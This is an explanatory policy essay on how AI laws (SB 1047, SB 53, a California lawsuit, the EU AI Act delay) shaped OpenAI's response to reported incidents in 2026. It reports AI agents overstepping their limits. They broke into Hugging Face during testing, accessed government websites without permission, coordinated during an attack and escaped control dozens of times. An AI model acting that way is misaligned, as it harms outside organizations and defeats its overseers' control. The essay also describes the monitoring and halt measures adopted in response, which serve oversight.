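Wiener is probably right about reporting. Under SB 1047, a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that clearly increased the risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that a break-in at one software company creates no such risk, but the argument for reporting looks stronger, because models that can break into one company without being asked could plausibly do the same to a hospital or a power company.

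It is less clear that SB 1047 would have *prevented* the break-in. The 72-hour reporting deadline would have started only when OpenAI learned of the incident, and OpenAI would have had no reason to use a kill switch before then. The bill's yearly audits would have begun in 2026, so OpenAI might not have finished its first one by July. An approaching audit might still have pushed OpenAI to monitor its tests better. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is the sort of failure an auditor would look for.

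Newsom's concern that SB 1047 covered only the largest models does not support his veto in this case, because the models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. His worry about innovation is harder to dismiss, because any rule strict enough to prevent such incidents would probably slow research.

### Two pauses and a request for regulation

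*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI first slowed down four weeks after its disclosure, when it announced on 18 August that it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks. Around the same time, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it delayed some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

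Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in but would leave out a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's data.

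OpenAI's request for more regulation could also benefit it commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who says stricter rules could form a "moat" around established developers because smaller ones would struggle to pay for compliance. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it was lobbying against state rules. For now this advantage would be fairly small, since the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Kimura accepts that the new rules may be necessary whatever OpenAI's motives.

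The second pause followed new incidents. In September OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and during the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

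Some of the changes have outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing the type of training that had caused the most concern.

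OpenAI's position in Washington was harder to reconcile with this. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) that leading AI executives met President Trump at the end of September and endorsed favouring self-regulation over government oversight. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend. The company may sincerely want binding rules, but it seems to have asked for them most clearly where it could also influence their details.

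### Complaints, a subpoena and a lawsuit

SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises legally binding, which lets outsiders look for violations. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

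OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project filed a second, simpler complaint in September. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.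 The company said it was confident it was complying with SB 53.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project about all three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. That is too little to change the plans of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a ruling that it had broken a safety law would hurt its reputation.

Like Musk's lawsuit, SB 53 may encourage companies to promise less. KQED cites a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger thresholds. The report doesn't establish why, and competition could explain it without SB 53. But SB 53 still gives companies that incentive, which works against deterrence. SB 1047 would have limited it by setting some duties that companies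 could not write for themselves.

State officials put more pressure on OpenAI after the break-in than SB 53 had. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened its own investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

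California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed signs that they had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

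OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said OpenAI took such incidents seriously and had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those older laws suit the case better because Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop risky testing without having to show that the break-in met SB 53's definition of a critical incident. A company that had studied only the gaps in SB 53 would therefore have underestimated its legal risk. Other AI developers now have a reason to remember that existing general laws still apply after a bill is defeated.

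### What moved OpenAI

The incident, the existing law and the prospect of a stricter law could each have made OpenAI more cautious. The timing and content of its changes give some indication of which mattered most.

Both pauses followed incidents, and the new safeguards address what had gone wrong. Cutting off live internet access makes it harder for a model in training to reach another company, and halting the model faster limits the damage if it does. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so they were more than symbolic. OpenAI learned from the break-in that its precautions did not work, and a company can respond to that without any threat of punishment.

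Still, OpenAI waited four weeks after its disclosure before the first pause. By then 15 states had written to it, and the press had reported that its agents had coordinated with one another during the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would want to know that it could control its models. The burden of responding to the incident had become large before any official filed a case.

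SB 53 probably contributed least. It did not cover the break-in or require a pause, and its fines are tiny. The Midas Project's first complaint led to no public enforcement, and the group says OpenAI then broke the law three more times. The law gave outsiders a framework to compare with OpenAI's conduct, which may have raised the chance of detecting a broken promise, but detection has not yet led to a penalty under SB 53.

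The expectation of stricter law explains OpenAI's request better than it explains the pauses. A company that thinks new rules are coming has good reason to propose its own version first, and OpenAI made its proposal four weeks before Newsom ordered state agencies to draft tougher rules. The second pause began two days after that order, but also just after OpenAI had found new incidents, so the order may have had nothing to do with it. Other industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown, and pausing is less of a competitive disadvantage if rivals are likely to slow down too.

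Bonta's allegation about the subpoenas, if true, is evidence against the idea that OpenAI had come to welcome oversight. But a company can want safer models and still withhold evidence from someone who might sue it. OpenAI's conduct after the lawsuit and the publicity are over will be better evidence, especially if the company finds another escape that no victim has noticed.

SB 1047 may have mattered mainly because it gave officials proposals to reuse. When Newsom wanted stronger rules in September 2026, he asked his agencies to consider outside evaluation and a kill switch, both of which he had vetoed two years earlier. On 1 December he said he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the November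 recommendations, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority".

If those bills pass, the veto will have delayed the main duties in SB 1047 by a few years instead of defeating them. Companies that remember this may take the next vetoed bill more seriously. But the proposals revived only after a series of highly publicized incidents, and a company that in 2024 expected no such incidents could reasonably have concluded that it had won.

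### Europe's postponement

In a different kind of setback, the European Union kept its AI Act but delayed strict requirements for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

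The postponement could weaken deterrence by rewarding companies that had not prepared. Companies that finished their compliance work on time paid for it 16 months earlier than necessary, and those that waited may now expect another extension. But unlike a veto, the amendment left companies with a fixed date and a known set of duties, so they can't safely assume that the rules will never apply.

No published study appears to have measured whether companies slowed their preparations. Slowing down would not be misconduct, because companies do not have to meet a requirement before it takes effect. The delayed duties also depend on how a system is used. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more to companies such as OpenAI, began to apply in August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. Researchers could compare companies' hiring for compliance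 with the postponed rules and with the unchanged ones, starting from November 2025, when the European Commission first proposed the delay.
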